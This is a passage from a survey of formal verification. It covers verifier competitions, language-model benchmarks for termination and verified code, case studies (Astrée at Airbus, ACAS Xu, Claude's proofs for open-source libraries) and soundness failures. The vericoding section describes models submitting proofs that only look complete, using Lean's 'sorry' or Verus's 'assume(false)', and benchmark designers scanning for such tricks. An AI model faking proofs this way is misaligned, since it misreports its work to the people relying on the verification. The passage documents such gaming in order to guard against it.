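| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

VGGNet16, the largest network in the table, was easier for the verifiers than the small transformers, partly because some of its specifications allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers contain attention, which is hard to bound, and they remained difficult even though the benchmark's designers had reduced the number of layers and simplified the rest. For the traffic signs, α,β-CROWN solved 36 instances, all by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any of the specifications.

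The designers of a benchmark also choose how hard it is. For CIFAR-100, they left out images for which the basic CROWN method could already prove robustness, so the 80% is not an estimate for ordinary images. For another benchmark, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with certified training and ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Only 5% ran out of time. He then picked 60 problems for the competition, including 36 that had taken more than 100 seconds or had not finished. α,β-CROWN solved 63% of the 60.

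The winning team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, alone or with others, and the participants voted on which benchmarks to include. This is a reasonable way to collect problems that matter to researchers, but it probably favours problems that existing tools can attempt. It doesn't produce a representative sample of the networks in use.

### How the organisers find wrong answers

Nobody knows the correct answer to most of these problems in advance. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no similar check for a proof, so they accept the answer "the property holds" unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. The points from fifteen correct answers offset the penalty for one wrong one, so a tool could raise its score by guessing if more than 93.75% of its guesses were right.

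The tool SobolBox comes close to doing this. It runs the network on selected inputs, searches for a violation near the inputs that come closest to one, and may report that the property holds if it finds none. Its developer describes these reports as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers nevertheless credited 204 of them as correct and counted only two of SobolBox's answers as wrong. On two benchmarks, SobolBox and α,β-CROWN both got full marks. SobolBox came twelfth overall because it couldn't handle most of the other problems, not because its answers lacked proofs.

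The results for vision transformers are harder to interpret. The tool ACT reported that the property holds in all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. The designers had removed problems for which an attack algorithm found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT's answers may all be correct, but a tool that always answered "holds" would have got the same result, and ACT gave seven wrong answers on a benchmark about distorted digits. More than two thirds of the points that α,β-CROWN lost in the regular track were lost on the vision transformer benchmark, because its score was measured against ACT's.

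Two benchmarks test soundness more directly:

- SAT ReLU turns 100 random logic puzzles with known answers into networks, much as Sälzer and Lange did in their hardness proof. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and two other tools solved all 100, while SuperSimple got 14 wrong.
- SoundnessBench has 60 problems, some with counterexamples that its designers hid from common attack algorithms. α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers and one wrong one, on a benchmark from its own team. Vibecheck solved 53 with no errors, and NeuralSAT solved 27 and got eight wrong.

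The "wrong answers" in these counts include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples, which Ladner and colleagues combine in a single total. The tool Agate had 955 wrong answers, mostly because a late bug invalidated the counterexamples it had found. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Rounding errors

Because many verifiers ignore rounding, an input close to the boundary between safe and unsafe can violate the specification in one calculation and satisfy it in another. Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples slightly outside the specified limits, so one tool could correctly prove a property and another could get credit for refuting it.

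The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the specification exactly, but still allow an error of up to 0.0001 in the output. A counterexample that needs this allowance earns full points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise a tool that reports a proof.

Contradictory answers can both earn points. One of the extended benchmarks has 50 problems about a cruise controller. The organisers credited α,β-CROWN with 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT with 17 counterexamples each. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, they must have accepted both a proof and a counterexample for at least one problem. An engineer using such a network in a real car would need to know which answer holds for the arithmetic of that car's computer.

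Some tools verify the code that runs a network, including its floating-point rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of C code, from single activation functions to whole networks, for testing such tools. The expected answers are known in advance, in some cases because the researchers tried every input.

### Ordinary programs

SV-COMP, the competition in which Beyer and Strejček tested 61 verifiers, also uses programs with known answers. A verifier earns 2 points for correctly reporting that a property holds and 1 for correctly reporting a violation. It loses 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for reporting that a faulty program is correct.

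UAutomizer ranked first overall for C programs in SV-COMP (2026), followed by CPAchecker and Symbiotic. PROTON won the termination category, ahead of UAutomizer and AProVE. The ranking differs by kind of property, and no tool came first in more than a few categories.

Results also vary greatly with the kind of program. On the Juliet collection of small test programs, many with deliberate errors, CPAchecker answered all 3,271 memory safety tasks correctly and got all 4,709 possible points. But on programs derived from hardware designs, where the task is to prove that the program never reaches an error, it got 327 of 1,951 points, and the best tool got 450.

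A total score doesn't show how many answers were wrong. A tool that raises one false alarm and proves eight more programs correct has the same score as a tool that does neither. A very negative score, however, does imply many errors. In a group of 6,789 programs that were all correct, the static analyser Infer scored −104,028. Each false alarm loses 16 points, so Infer must have raised false alarms on at least 6,502 of the programs, or 96%. The organisers ran Infer without its developers' participation, so the setup may not have suited it.

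SV-COMP has a partial remedy for unsupported answers. A verifier supplies a witness, a description of its evidence, and a separate tool called a validator checks it. SV-COMP also ranks the validators. MetaVal came first for properties about reaching an error, and UAutomizer for arithmetic overflow. New formats start with few validators. Beyer and Strejček report three verifiers but only one validator for the 254 tasks in the new SV-LIB format.

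### Language models that judge termination

Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave five language models the 2,328 C programs from SV-COMP's 2025 termination category, of which 1,527 always terminate and 801 can run forever. The models had to answer "terminates", "runs forever" or "unknown". For "runs forever", they also had to provide a witness, which is a graph with a path from the start of the program to a cycle that the program can repeat endlessly. UAutomizer checked these witnesses.

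The scoring followed SV-COMP, so a wrong "terminates" carried a 32-point penalty. To avoid such penalties, Sultan and colleagues took ten answers from the same model, ignored any that were "unknown", and used the verdict only if the rest all agreed. Otherwise they recorded "unknown".

| Model | Score | No agreement among the ten answers | Valid witnesses among correct "runs forever" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
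| GPT-5 | 3,520 | 3% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 | 8% | 40.7% |
| CWM | 3,129 | 22% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,895 | 23% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 546 | 30% | 27.3% |

Of the conventional tools, only PROTON scored higher than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Voting helped the weaker models most. With a single answer per program instead of a vote, Qwen3-32B scored 225 rather than 2,895, and GPT-4o scored −5,145. The comparison does not control for computing resources, because the conventional tools had at most 15 minutes of processor time per program and the models ran on different hardware.

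The witnesses were much worse than the verdicts. GPT-5 made no formatting errors, but UAutomizer rejected more than half of the witnesses GPT-5 gave for correct "runs forever" verdicts. Sultan and colleagues also tried a simpler kind of evidence, a logical formula describing which inputs make the program run forever. The models tended to do worse on longer programs.

Most of the points required no evidence. A correct "terminates" earned 2 points without any proof, even though proving termination requires a ranking function or something equivalent. A correct "runs forever" earned 1 point, and only with a valid witness. A model with perfect verdicts and no valid witnesses would have scored 3,054 of 3,855 points before the competition weighted the different groups of programs.

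A prediction of this kind is not a proof, even if the model is nearly always right. For example, a prediction that the Collatz loop always ends is probably right, but no one has proved it. A model's accuracy on 2,328 programs gives some reason to believe its verdict on a similar program. That accuracy doesn't show which verdicts are wrong, and it may not carry over to other kinds of programs. The test programs are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

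Ten matching answers don't change this. They come from one model, so they can all contain the same mistake.

The five models date from 2025 or earlier. Li and colleagues' RAINFALL uses a newer model, but only to propose ranking functions for a verifier to check. Predictions can still be useful in such a system, for example in deciding whether to look first for a ranking function or an endless run.

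### Errors in C programs written by language models

In the FormAI studies, Norbert Tihanyi and colleagues used ESBMC, a bounded model checker, to check C programs written by language models. For the 2023 study, they had GPT-3.5 write 112,000 programs, and ESBMC found vulnerabilities such as buffer overflows in 51% of them. A follow-up study of 331,000 programs from nine models found vulnerabilities in at least 62%.

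These rates are lower bounds because a bounded check can miss errors that occur only after more steps than it covers. The prompts asked for ordinary small programs and did not ask the models to make them secure. The models tested are now several generations old, so the rates are not an estimate for current ones. The method is still a good way to find errors in model-written code, because each warning comes with a counterexample that a programmer can examine.

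### Programs written together with their proofs

A model can also be given a formal specification and required to write both a program and a proof, checkable by computer, that the program meets the specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) call this vericoding in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*. One task is to write a program that adds two binary numbers given as lists of digits. The specification requires the result to contain only 0s and 1s and to represent the sum of the two inputs.

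The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and 10,868 of them passed the quality checks. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while a Lean user normally has to write out more of the steps. Each model had five attempts at most of the tasks and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

Bursuc and colleagues report success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if any model they tested solved it. The rates for single models are lower. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the best single-model rates for Dafny and Verus, and *AutoSpec* (2026) gives the best one for Lean, which GPT-5 achieved.

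| Language | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% |

The combined rate is useful for someone who can run several models on each task, since the proof checker will identify any correct solution. Termination verdicts come with no such check, so if five models disagree about whether a program terminates, the user still has to decide which one to believe.

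Such a test has to guard against proofs that only look complete. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands for a missing proof, and a file that contains it still compiles. Stanford's launch page for another benchmark, VeriBench, shows a file that defines addition, passes two tests and states two theorems, both with "sorry" in place of a proof. In Verus, the command "assume(false)" has a similar effect, because anything follows from a false assumption. Bursuc and colleagues searched the models' answers for such tricks, including some they discovered during the experiments.

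### Flawed specifications

A valid proof establishes little if the specification is too weak. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Bursuc and colleagues examined a random sample of translated specifications by hand and found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. Some had lost conditions when a language model translated them from another language, and others were incomplete in the human-written version.

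*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) tested newer models on only 423 of the Lean tasks. It left out the groups whose specifications came from ordinary English, from Python programs or partly from code collected on GitHub. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because language models had translated 234 of the remaining specifications from Dafny or Verus.

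Specifications that models write themselves are also difficult to grade. The CLEVER benchmark grades them by requiring a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a reference version. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) examined this method using three coding agents, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and concluded that scoring by equivalence can obscure what the agents are able to certify.

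### Larger programs and newer agents

Most vericoding tasks require a single function, whereas real software consists of many functions that depend on one another. *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can build whole verified repositories in Lean. It evaluates Codex with GPT-5.5 at two reasoning-effort levels, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. The agent writes both the code and the proofs in one version of the test, and only the proofs in the other.

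An agent gets credit in *Vero* only if it proves every specification in a repository. Partial credit would be misleading, because an agent could earn it by proving only the easy specifications. An agent that proves 19 of 20 properties of a payment system, for example, may have failed to prove the last one because its code lets someone withdraw the same money twice.

The newest of these tests, *AutoSpec*, appeared in November 2026. It tested eight coding agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on Lean tasks in two tiers of difficulty. All eight did worse on the harder tier, and the benchmark remains "far from saturated". Most of the agents could make at most 100 tool calls per task, such as running Lean on a draft of the proof. An agent that fails within 100 calls might succeed with 1,000, so the scores may understate what these agents can prove with a larger budget.

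## Case reports from flight software, collision avoidance and open-source libraries

In a competition, a tool that cannot solve a problem moves on to the next one, but engineers who need a proof about a particular program can improve the tool, correct the program or change the specification until the proof succeeds. Case reports describe this work and what remained unproved.

### Astrée and the Airbus flight software

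On a fly-by-wire aircraft, software turns the pilot's control movements into commands for the rudder and other moving surfaces. A software crash in flight could be fatal. In the space industry, a programming error that caused an arithmetic overflow destroyed the Ariane 5 rocket on its maiden flight. IEEE CSS (2019) credits that accident with renewing interest in formal verification.

Mauborgne's *ASTRÉE* describes what Airbus needed from an analysis tool. The company had no formal specifications for its software. Strict production rules had left very few bugs, so a tool that only looked for bugs would have been of little use. Airbus could neither hire highly educated experts to run the tool nor investigate large numbers of false alarms.

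The tool also had to handle floating-point arithmetic, and Mauborgne mentions the Patriot missile system as a warning about rounding. That system counted time in tenths of a second, and one tenth can't be stored exactly in binary. Each count was off by about a ten-millionth of a second, which added up to a third of a second after 100 hours, long enough for an incoming missile to travel more than 500 metres.

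Proving the absence of run-time errors suited Airbus because nobody has to write a specification for it. The C language already defines which operations are errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, classify the absence of these errors as a safety property, since a C program's behaviour is undefined after one occurs. Proving anything else about the program therefore requires ruling them out first.

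Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure (ENS) in Paris started the project informally in December 2001, aiming to specialise an analyser for one family of programs. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2005) describes that family as large control programs generated automatically from synchronous specifications. Synchronous software repeats a cycle driven by a clock, in which it reads the sensors, computes, sends the commands and waits for the next tick. Generated code also repeats a small number of patterns, so an abstract domain that can handle a pattern once can handle thousands of copies.

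Digital filters are one such pattern. A filter smooths a signal by combining each new reading with its earlier outputs. Suppose the new output is 1.5 times the last output, minus 0.7 times the one before that, plus a reading between −1 and 1. If both earlier outputs lie between −*M* and *M*, an interval analyser can only derive that the new one lies between −(2.2*M* + 1) and 2.2*M* + 1. This range is always wider than the one before, so no finite interval is an inductive invariant, and the analyser warns of an overflow that can't happen.

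An ellipse can bound the filter's output where intervals cannot. Let *x* be the latest output and *y* the one before it, and let *Q* = *x*² − 1.5*xy* + 0.7*y*². When the reading is 0, one step of the filter multiplies *Q* by 0.7, and so √*Q* by about 0.837. A reading between −1 and 1 adds at most 1 to √*Q*. If √*Q* is at most 6.2, it is therefore at most 0.837 × 6.2 + 1 ≈ 6.19 after the next step. This makes "√*Q* ≤ 6.2" an inductive invariant, so the output always stays between −14 and 14. Astrée has a domain of ellipses for this purpose, and Cousot (2007) lists filters among the patterns for which its designers added special abstractions.

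Another special abstraction deals with rounding errors that accumulate. If rounding can increase a value by one part in ten million per cycle, and the program runs 100 cycles per second, no fixed bound holds forever. But a ten-hour flight has only 3.6 million cycles, so the value can grow by at most 43% during the flight. A proof of this kind assumes that the system runs no longer than the stated time.

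Astrée also uses octagons. It can split an analysis into separate cases, which removes false alarms such as the division-by-zero warning for a divisor that is either −1 or 1.

Delmas and Souyris call the whole process a "twofold specialisation". The designers adapt the analyser to a family of programs, and the user then fine-tunes it for each program. The user can also supply facts about the environment, such as the range of a sensor. ENS lists missing facts of this kind as one cause of false alarms. If a supplied fact is wrong, the proof no longer applies to the real aircraft.

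In 2003, Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors. The program had 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took 80 minutes and 300 MB of memory on a PC, according to AbsInt, the company that sells the tool. ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* describes this as the first time the researchers reached their goal of zero false alarms. Analyzing the control code of the larger A380 took 14 hours and also produced no false alarms. In 2008, Astrée proved the absence of run-time errors in a C version of the software that docked an unmanned European cargo ship with the International Space Station.

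Most of the effort went into building and adapting the analyser, which took about two years and is not counted in the 80 minutes. Reaching zero alarms mattered because a single unexplained alarm would have left the proof unfinished. Souyris and Delmas explain that Airbus had to eliminate even a small number of initial false alarms, for safety and industrial reasons.

The result does not show that the software sends the right commands. A program that turned the rudder left whenever the pilot asked for right could pass the same analysis. Astrée was also originally designed only for sequential programs, not concurrent ones, in which several tasks run at once and can interrupt one another. Miné and Delmas present an extension for concurrent programs, AstréeA, which reports few false alarms rather than none. *INS*, the French research agency ANR's description of the AstréeA project, calls this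 problem "much harder".

### ACAS Xu

A code generator, not machine learning, produced the Airbus code. The best-known case with trained networks is ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft on when to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its developers first calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in a table of over 2 GB, which raised concerns about the memory of certified aircraft computers. Networks trained to reproduce the table need less than 3 MB.

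The prototype had 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and a range of times until the two aircraft would be at the same height. Each network had 300 ReLUs. It took the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds as inputs, and scored five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system chose the one with the lowest score. Engineers had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but infinitely many possible inputs lie between the tested ones.

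In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues wrote ten properties and built a tool to look for inputs that violate them. The tool extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. It gives each ReLU separate variables for its input and output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function.

One example network computes ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*), which always equals *x*. Reluplex can check whether some *x* between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. It starts with every variable at 0 and raises the network's output to 0.5. The first ReLU's output must then rise to 0.5 too, although its input is still 0. Reluplex repairs this by setting the input to 0.5, which makes *x* 0.5 and the second ReLU's input −0.5. The second ReLU correctly outputs 0, so Reluplex has found an answer without splitting the problem into cases.

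In the ACAS Xu tests, Reluplex split on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often gave bounds tight enough to determine whether each of the others was active or inactive.

| Property | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold if the intruder is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out |
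| 2 | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score in similar conditions | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 |
| 3 and 4 | The advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations with the intruder directly ahead | Both proved for 42 networks |
| 5 | The advice is "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | Proved for 1 network |
| 7 | The advice is never a strong turn if the vertical separation is large | Timed out for 1 network |
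| 8 | After "weak left", with large vertical separation, the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Refuted for 1 network |
| 6, 9 and 10 | The advice is consistent within a particular region of inputs | Each proved for 1 network |

Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 claims, refuted 36 and timed out on five. The claims it settled took about ten days of computing.

The two refuted properties led to different decisions. For property 8, the counterexample showed that a network's output contradicted the table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, Katz and colleagues reported that the violations were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. That may be reasonable, but it means the specification was wrong for 35 of the 36 networks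 and that a person had to notice the error.

Katz and colleagues also tested robustness around five inputs to one network. Around three of them, no change of up to 0.1 in the network's scaled inputs could alter the advice. Around the other two, the smallest change that could alter the advice was between 0.025 and 0.05. They could prove robustness for all inputs at once only on small networks.

Reluplex's proofs are subject to rounding error because it used ordinary floating-point arithmetic. It checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues write that these measures raise confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness.

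These problems are now easy. In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN completely solved the ACAS Xu benchmark, which used the same ten properties and tested the first four on all 45 networks. Researchers still build on the older method. For example, *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a framework for convolutional networks, a common design for processing images.

Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice. None requires the aircraft to avoid a collision, which is the system's purpose. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the advice prevents collisions. They suggested combining their method with earlier work by Jeannin and others, who had looked for starting situations from which the table-based controller would never lead to a collision.

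Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran published a closed-loop analysis of the ACAS Xu prototype in 2022. They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows all advice instantly, ideal manoeuvres, and an intruder that only flies straight. They divided the possible states into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to see which cells could lead to one. Where this failed to prove safety, they used smaller cells, until they found encounters in which the original networks steered the aircraft into a collision.

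The verification result for the related VerticalCAS networks also depended on the closed loop, because it changed with the pilot's assumed response to the advice. Checking properties of a single network output could not have revealed that difference.

### Claude's proofs for open-source libraries

The third case concerns ordinary software, but an AI model wrote the proofs. Many open-source libraries have fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs and check for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short program that receives a string of bytes and passes it to the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests continuously.

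Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 of these libraries. The researchers turned existing fuzz tests into specifications, so they did not have to write a new one for each library. A fuzz test checks that the program runs without failing on the inputs it tries, while the corresponding theorem covers every input up to a certain size.

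EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the size limit as 64 MB. The number of possible inputs below that limit has more than 150 million digits. The theorem rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers write into their code) for all of these inputs at each of the 239 entry points.

The proofs cover compiled RISC-V programs and assume a single thread, no code loaded separately at run time, a fixed amount of memory, and a Linux system that behaves as the model describes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, lists problems with multiple threads, dynamically linked code and misbehaving hardware as risks outside this model. The proofs also cover only the code that the entry points use, so a function that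 no fuzz test calls could still contain a memory error.

It is less clear whether the theorem rules out endless loops. EconoTimes writes that the programs "would exit normally", which taken literally means that they always terminate. But people also use such phrases to mean only that no run ends in a crash, which is true of a program stuck in a loop. Until someone has checked the formal statement, it is safer to rely only on the absence of crashes, which both readings include. Termination matters for security too, because an attacker can disable a server with a file that makes it loop forever.

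### Deductive proofs and automatic analysis

Claude wrote its proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant. Someone has to supply the argument, including an invariant for every loop, and a small part of Rocq called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. For a loop that reads an input one byte at a time, the invariant might be that the position *i* is never greater than the length *n*. The loop reads a byte only if *i* < *n*, so the read stays inside the input, and *i* + 1 is still at most *n* afterwards. In compiled code, the proof also has to track which processor register holds *i* and show that nothing else overwrites that register.

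Astrée finds such invariants automatically, but only those that its domains can express. Because its designers did the difficult work in advance, a new program of the same family needs only a few hours of computing and some tuning. In Rocq, every program needs its own proof, but the proof's author can use any invariant they can state. Users of Astrée have to trust the analyser's code, while users of a Rocq proof have to trust the kernel, the specification and the model of the machine, but not the author.

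Proof checking is suitable for language models. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. This is true of proofs, but errors in the specification still matter because the checker accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement.

The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Nobody will read a proof that long, but people don't need to as long as they read the specification and the model.

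Some of the theorems were false at first because the libraries had bugs. According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. In these cases, the proof applies to the corrected code, so users are protected only once they install it.

The project also included two stronger proofs. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof in Verus that the interpreter follows Python's semantics. The researchers tested the interpreter by running more than 1.7 million random programs in both it and CPython, the standard interpreter. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the remaining programs, up to about 850, were all known edge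 cases. This comparison is useful even after a proof because it can expose errors in the formal description of Python.

### The comparison with seL4

Before language models could write proofs, the usual example of how much work verification takes was seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what all other programs may do). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Claude's proofs are 900 times as long, and Anthropic reported that the work took a few weeks.

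The contrast is real but exaggerates the gain. Fifteen people signed Anthropic's report. If all fifteen had worked full-time for four weeks, the total would be a little over one person-year, not counting any earlier work on tools and models. The seL4 team also had to develop many of its methods from scratch, and by its own account spent about nine of its 20 person-years on general tools and libraries.

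The theorems are also very different. seL4's developers proved that the C code does exactly what its specification requires. Claude's theorem requires only that the image library not crash, so a library that decodes every picture incorrectly can satisfy it. The zlib proof is closer to seL4's, though it covers one algorithm rather than a whole kernel.

The seL4 proofs also became stronger over time. At first they did not rule out errors introduced by a faulty compiler when translating the C code. *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (microkerneldude, 2021) explains that a further proof removed this risk by covering the machine code. *Proof that seL4 enforces integrity established for RISC-V* describes the next step, a proof that the kernel prevents a program from changing data without authorisation.

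AI-written proofs now often start with machine code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a Linux process running an x86 program from beginning to end. Leip gives the same reason for starting with machine code as the seL4 developers, that users no longer have to trust the compiler. The method also works for programs written in any language.

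In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's agents to verify libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol used by the messaging app Signal. The properties go well beyond the absence of crashes and include forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages.

| Project | Code | Property | Lines of proof |
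|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | The code does exactly what the specification requires | 200,000 |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 test programs from 123 libraries | No crash on inputs under 64 MB | 180 million |
| AlphaProof Code | Machine code of libsignal | Secrecy and authentication of messages | 6.5 million |

The libsignal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, which people have to review because no checker can prove them correct. This is far less than 6.5 million lines, but three times the length of the seL4 kernel.

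Proofs about a simplified copy of a program take even less work, but they are weaker. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 translated a software kit for building agents into Lean and found enough errors for 16 sets of corrections. They regard this as an excellent way to find bugs, but a proof about the Lean version applies to the real code only if the two behave alike. They also argue that writing the specification and the model of the program is now the bottleneck.

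### What the successful projects share

Each of these projects began with only a partial description of what the software should do. Airbus used the C language's definition of errors, Anthropic and Theorem used the libraries' existing tests, and Katz and colleagues could compare the networks with a table. Working from partial descriptions made the projects feasible, but it also left much about the software unproved. For ACAS Xu, the most important property was not among those that were easy to state.

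The programs also suited the tools. The Airbus code ran in a fixed cycle without concurrency, the ACAS Xu networks had only 300 ReLUs each, and the RISC-V programs had a single thread. ANR attributes Astrée's zero false alarms to its specialisation for one class of properties and programs, and notes that most commercial analysers do produce false alarms. A team with a different kind of program can't expect the same result from the same tool.

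When a proof failed, Astrée's designers added domains, Claude corrected libraries, and Katz and colleagues reconsidered a property. A project is less likely to succeed if nobody is able or allowed to make such changes, however good its verifier is.

Case reports can't show how often projects succeed, because teams that give up rarely write about it. Most of the reports here also come from people with an interest in the outcome. AbsInt sells Astrée, Anthropic sells Claude, and Katz and colleagues designed the tool they tested. Katz and colleagues did publish their timeouts, which let later researchers measure progress on the same problems.

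Anthropic has similarly published specifications for entry points that Claude could not verify. Other teams can use these to find out whether Claude failed because the programs have bugs, the proofs are hard, or the model of the machine leaves something out. The 123 libraries are a minority of the more than 1,000 projects that OSS-Fuzz tests, so their success does not show how the rest would fare.

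## Where a proved property failed in the running system

A valid proof applies only to the system as modeled. The running system may do arithmetic differently from the model, the verifier may contain a bug, or the specification may leave out something people need. Researchers have found examples of all three.

### Arithmetic that depends on the order

Most network verifiers prove bounds on an ideal network with exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round. A double-precision floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ it can represent only every second whole number. A computer that works from left to right therefore gets

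2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

A bound on the ideal network may not hold for the deployed one, because rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) illustrates this with 2⁵³ + 1, which rounds to 2⁵³ in double-precision arithmetic. As a result, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. A network adds up long lists of numbers, and the order depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once. When processors share the work, the order can also change from one run to the next.

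An analyser can allow for rounding by always rounding the lower end of an interval down and the upper end up, but the interval can still miss the output of a computer that adds the terms in a different order. If the analyser evaluates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right, every step is exact and the result is [1, 1]. That interval contains the exact answer, but a computer that evaluates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ outputs 0. If the analyser had used this second order, it would have got [0, 2], which contains both results. Szász and colleagues prove that adding the terms from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest result a computer could produce. They suspect that finding the order that gives the lowest result is NP-hard.

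Szász and colleagues also tested well-known verifiers on networks designed to behave differently in different computing environments. Every verifier certified a property that failed in at least one environment. This matters most when the network comes from someone who might want to hide something. An ordinary network's outputs usually differ only slightly between environments, but the differences can still matter for inputs near a decision boundary. Szász and colleagues cite work in which reordering the operations was enough to produce inputs that a network got wrong.

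A verifier could cover every order of addition by adding a safety margin. A standard result in numerical analysis bounds the rounding error in a sum of *n* numbers, added in any order, by (*n* − 1)*u* times the total of their absolute values, where *u* is 2⁻⁵³ for double precision and 2⁻²⁴ for single precision. For 1,000 single-precision numbers with absolute values totalling 100, the margin is about 0.006. For the three-term sum above it is about 4, because the margin depends on the size of the terms rather than the result. Such margins loosen the bounds, and computing them requires knowing the precision in advance.

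Fixed-point arithmetic removes the dependence on order. It stores every number as a whole multiple of some unit, such as 1/1,000, so additions are exact unless the result is too large to store. Multiplications still round, but by a limited amount. Converting the trained network to this format changes its behaviour slightly, so the proof must be about the converted network.

Developers who keep floating-point numbers can instead fix the precision, the rounding and the order of operations, and have the verifier follow the same order. Proofs about compiled code, such as Claude's for RISC-V programs, can rely on the order of operations given in the instructions. This approach can't be used on hardware that changes the order between runs.

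Tools that analyse a network's floating-point C code are still limited. Software verifiers had 900 seconds for each test problem in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* and mostly gave no definite answer. About 3% of all verdicts were wrong. A quarter of the definite answers from one verifier, UAutomizer, were false alarms, and another, PeSCo, reported some unsafe programs as safe.

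### Bugs in the verifiers

In the 2023 neural network verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem about vision transformers, and no other tool could refute any of them. The organisers later found that Marabou's results were unsound.

To test verifiers more directly, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained the 26 small networks in *SoundnessBench*, which contain 206 hidden counterexamples in total. Training made each network misclassify a few chosen inputs and resist attacks everywhere else. In the two networks they examined more closely, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from correctly classified inputs, on a scale from −1 to 1, so attack algorithms missed them.

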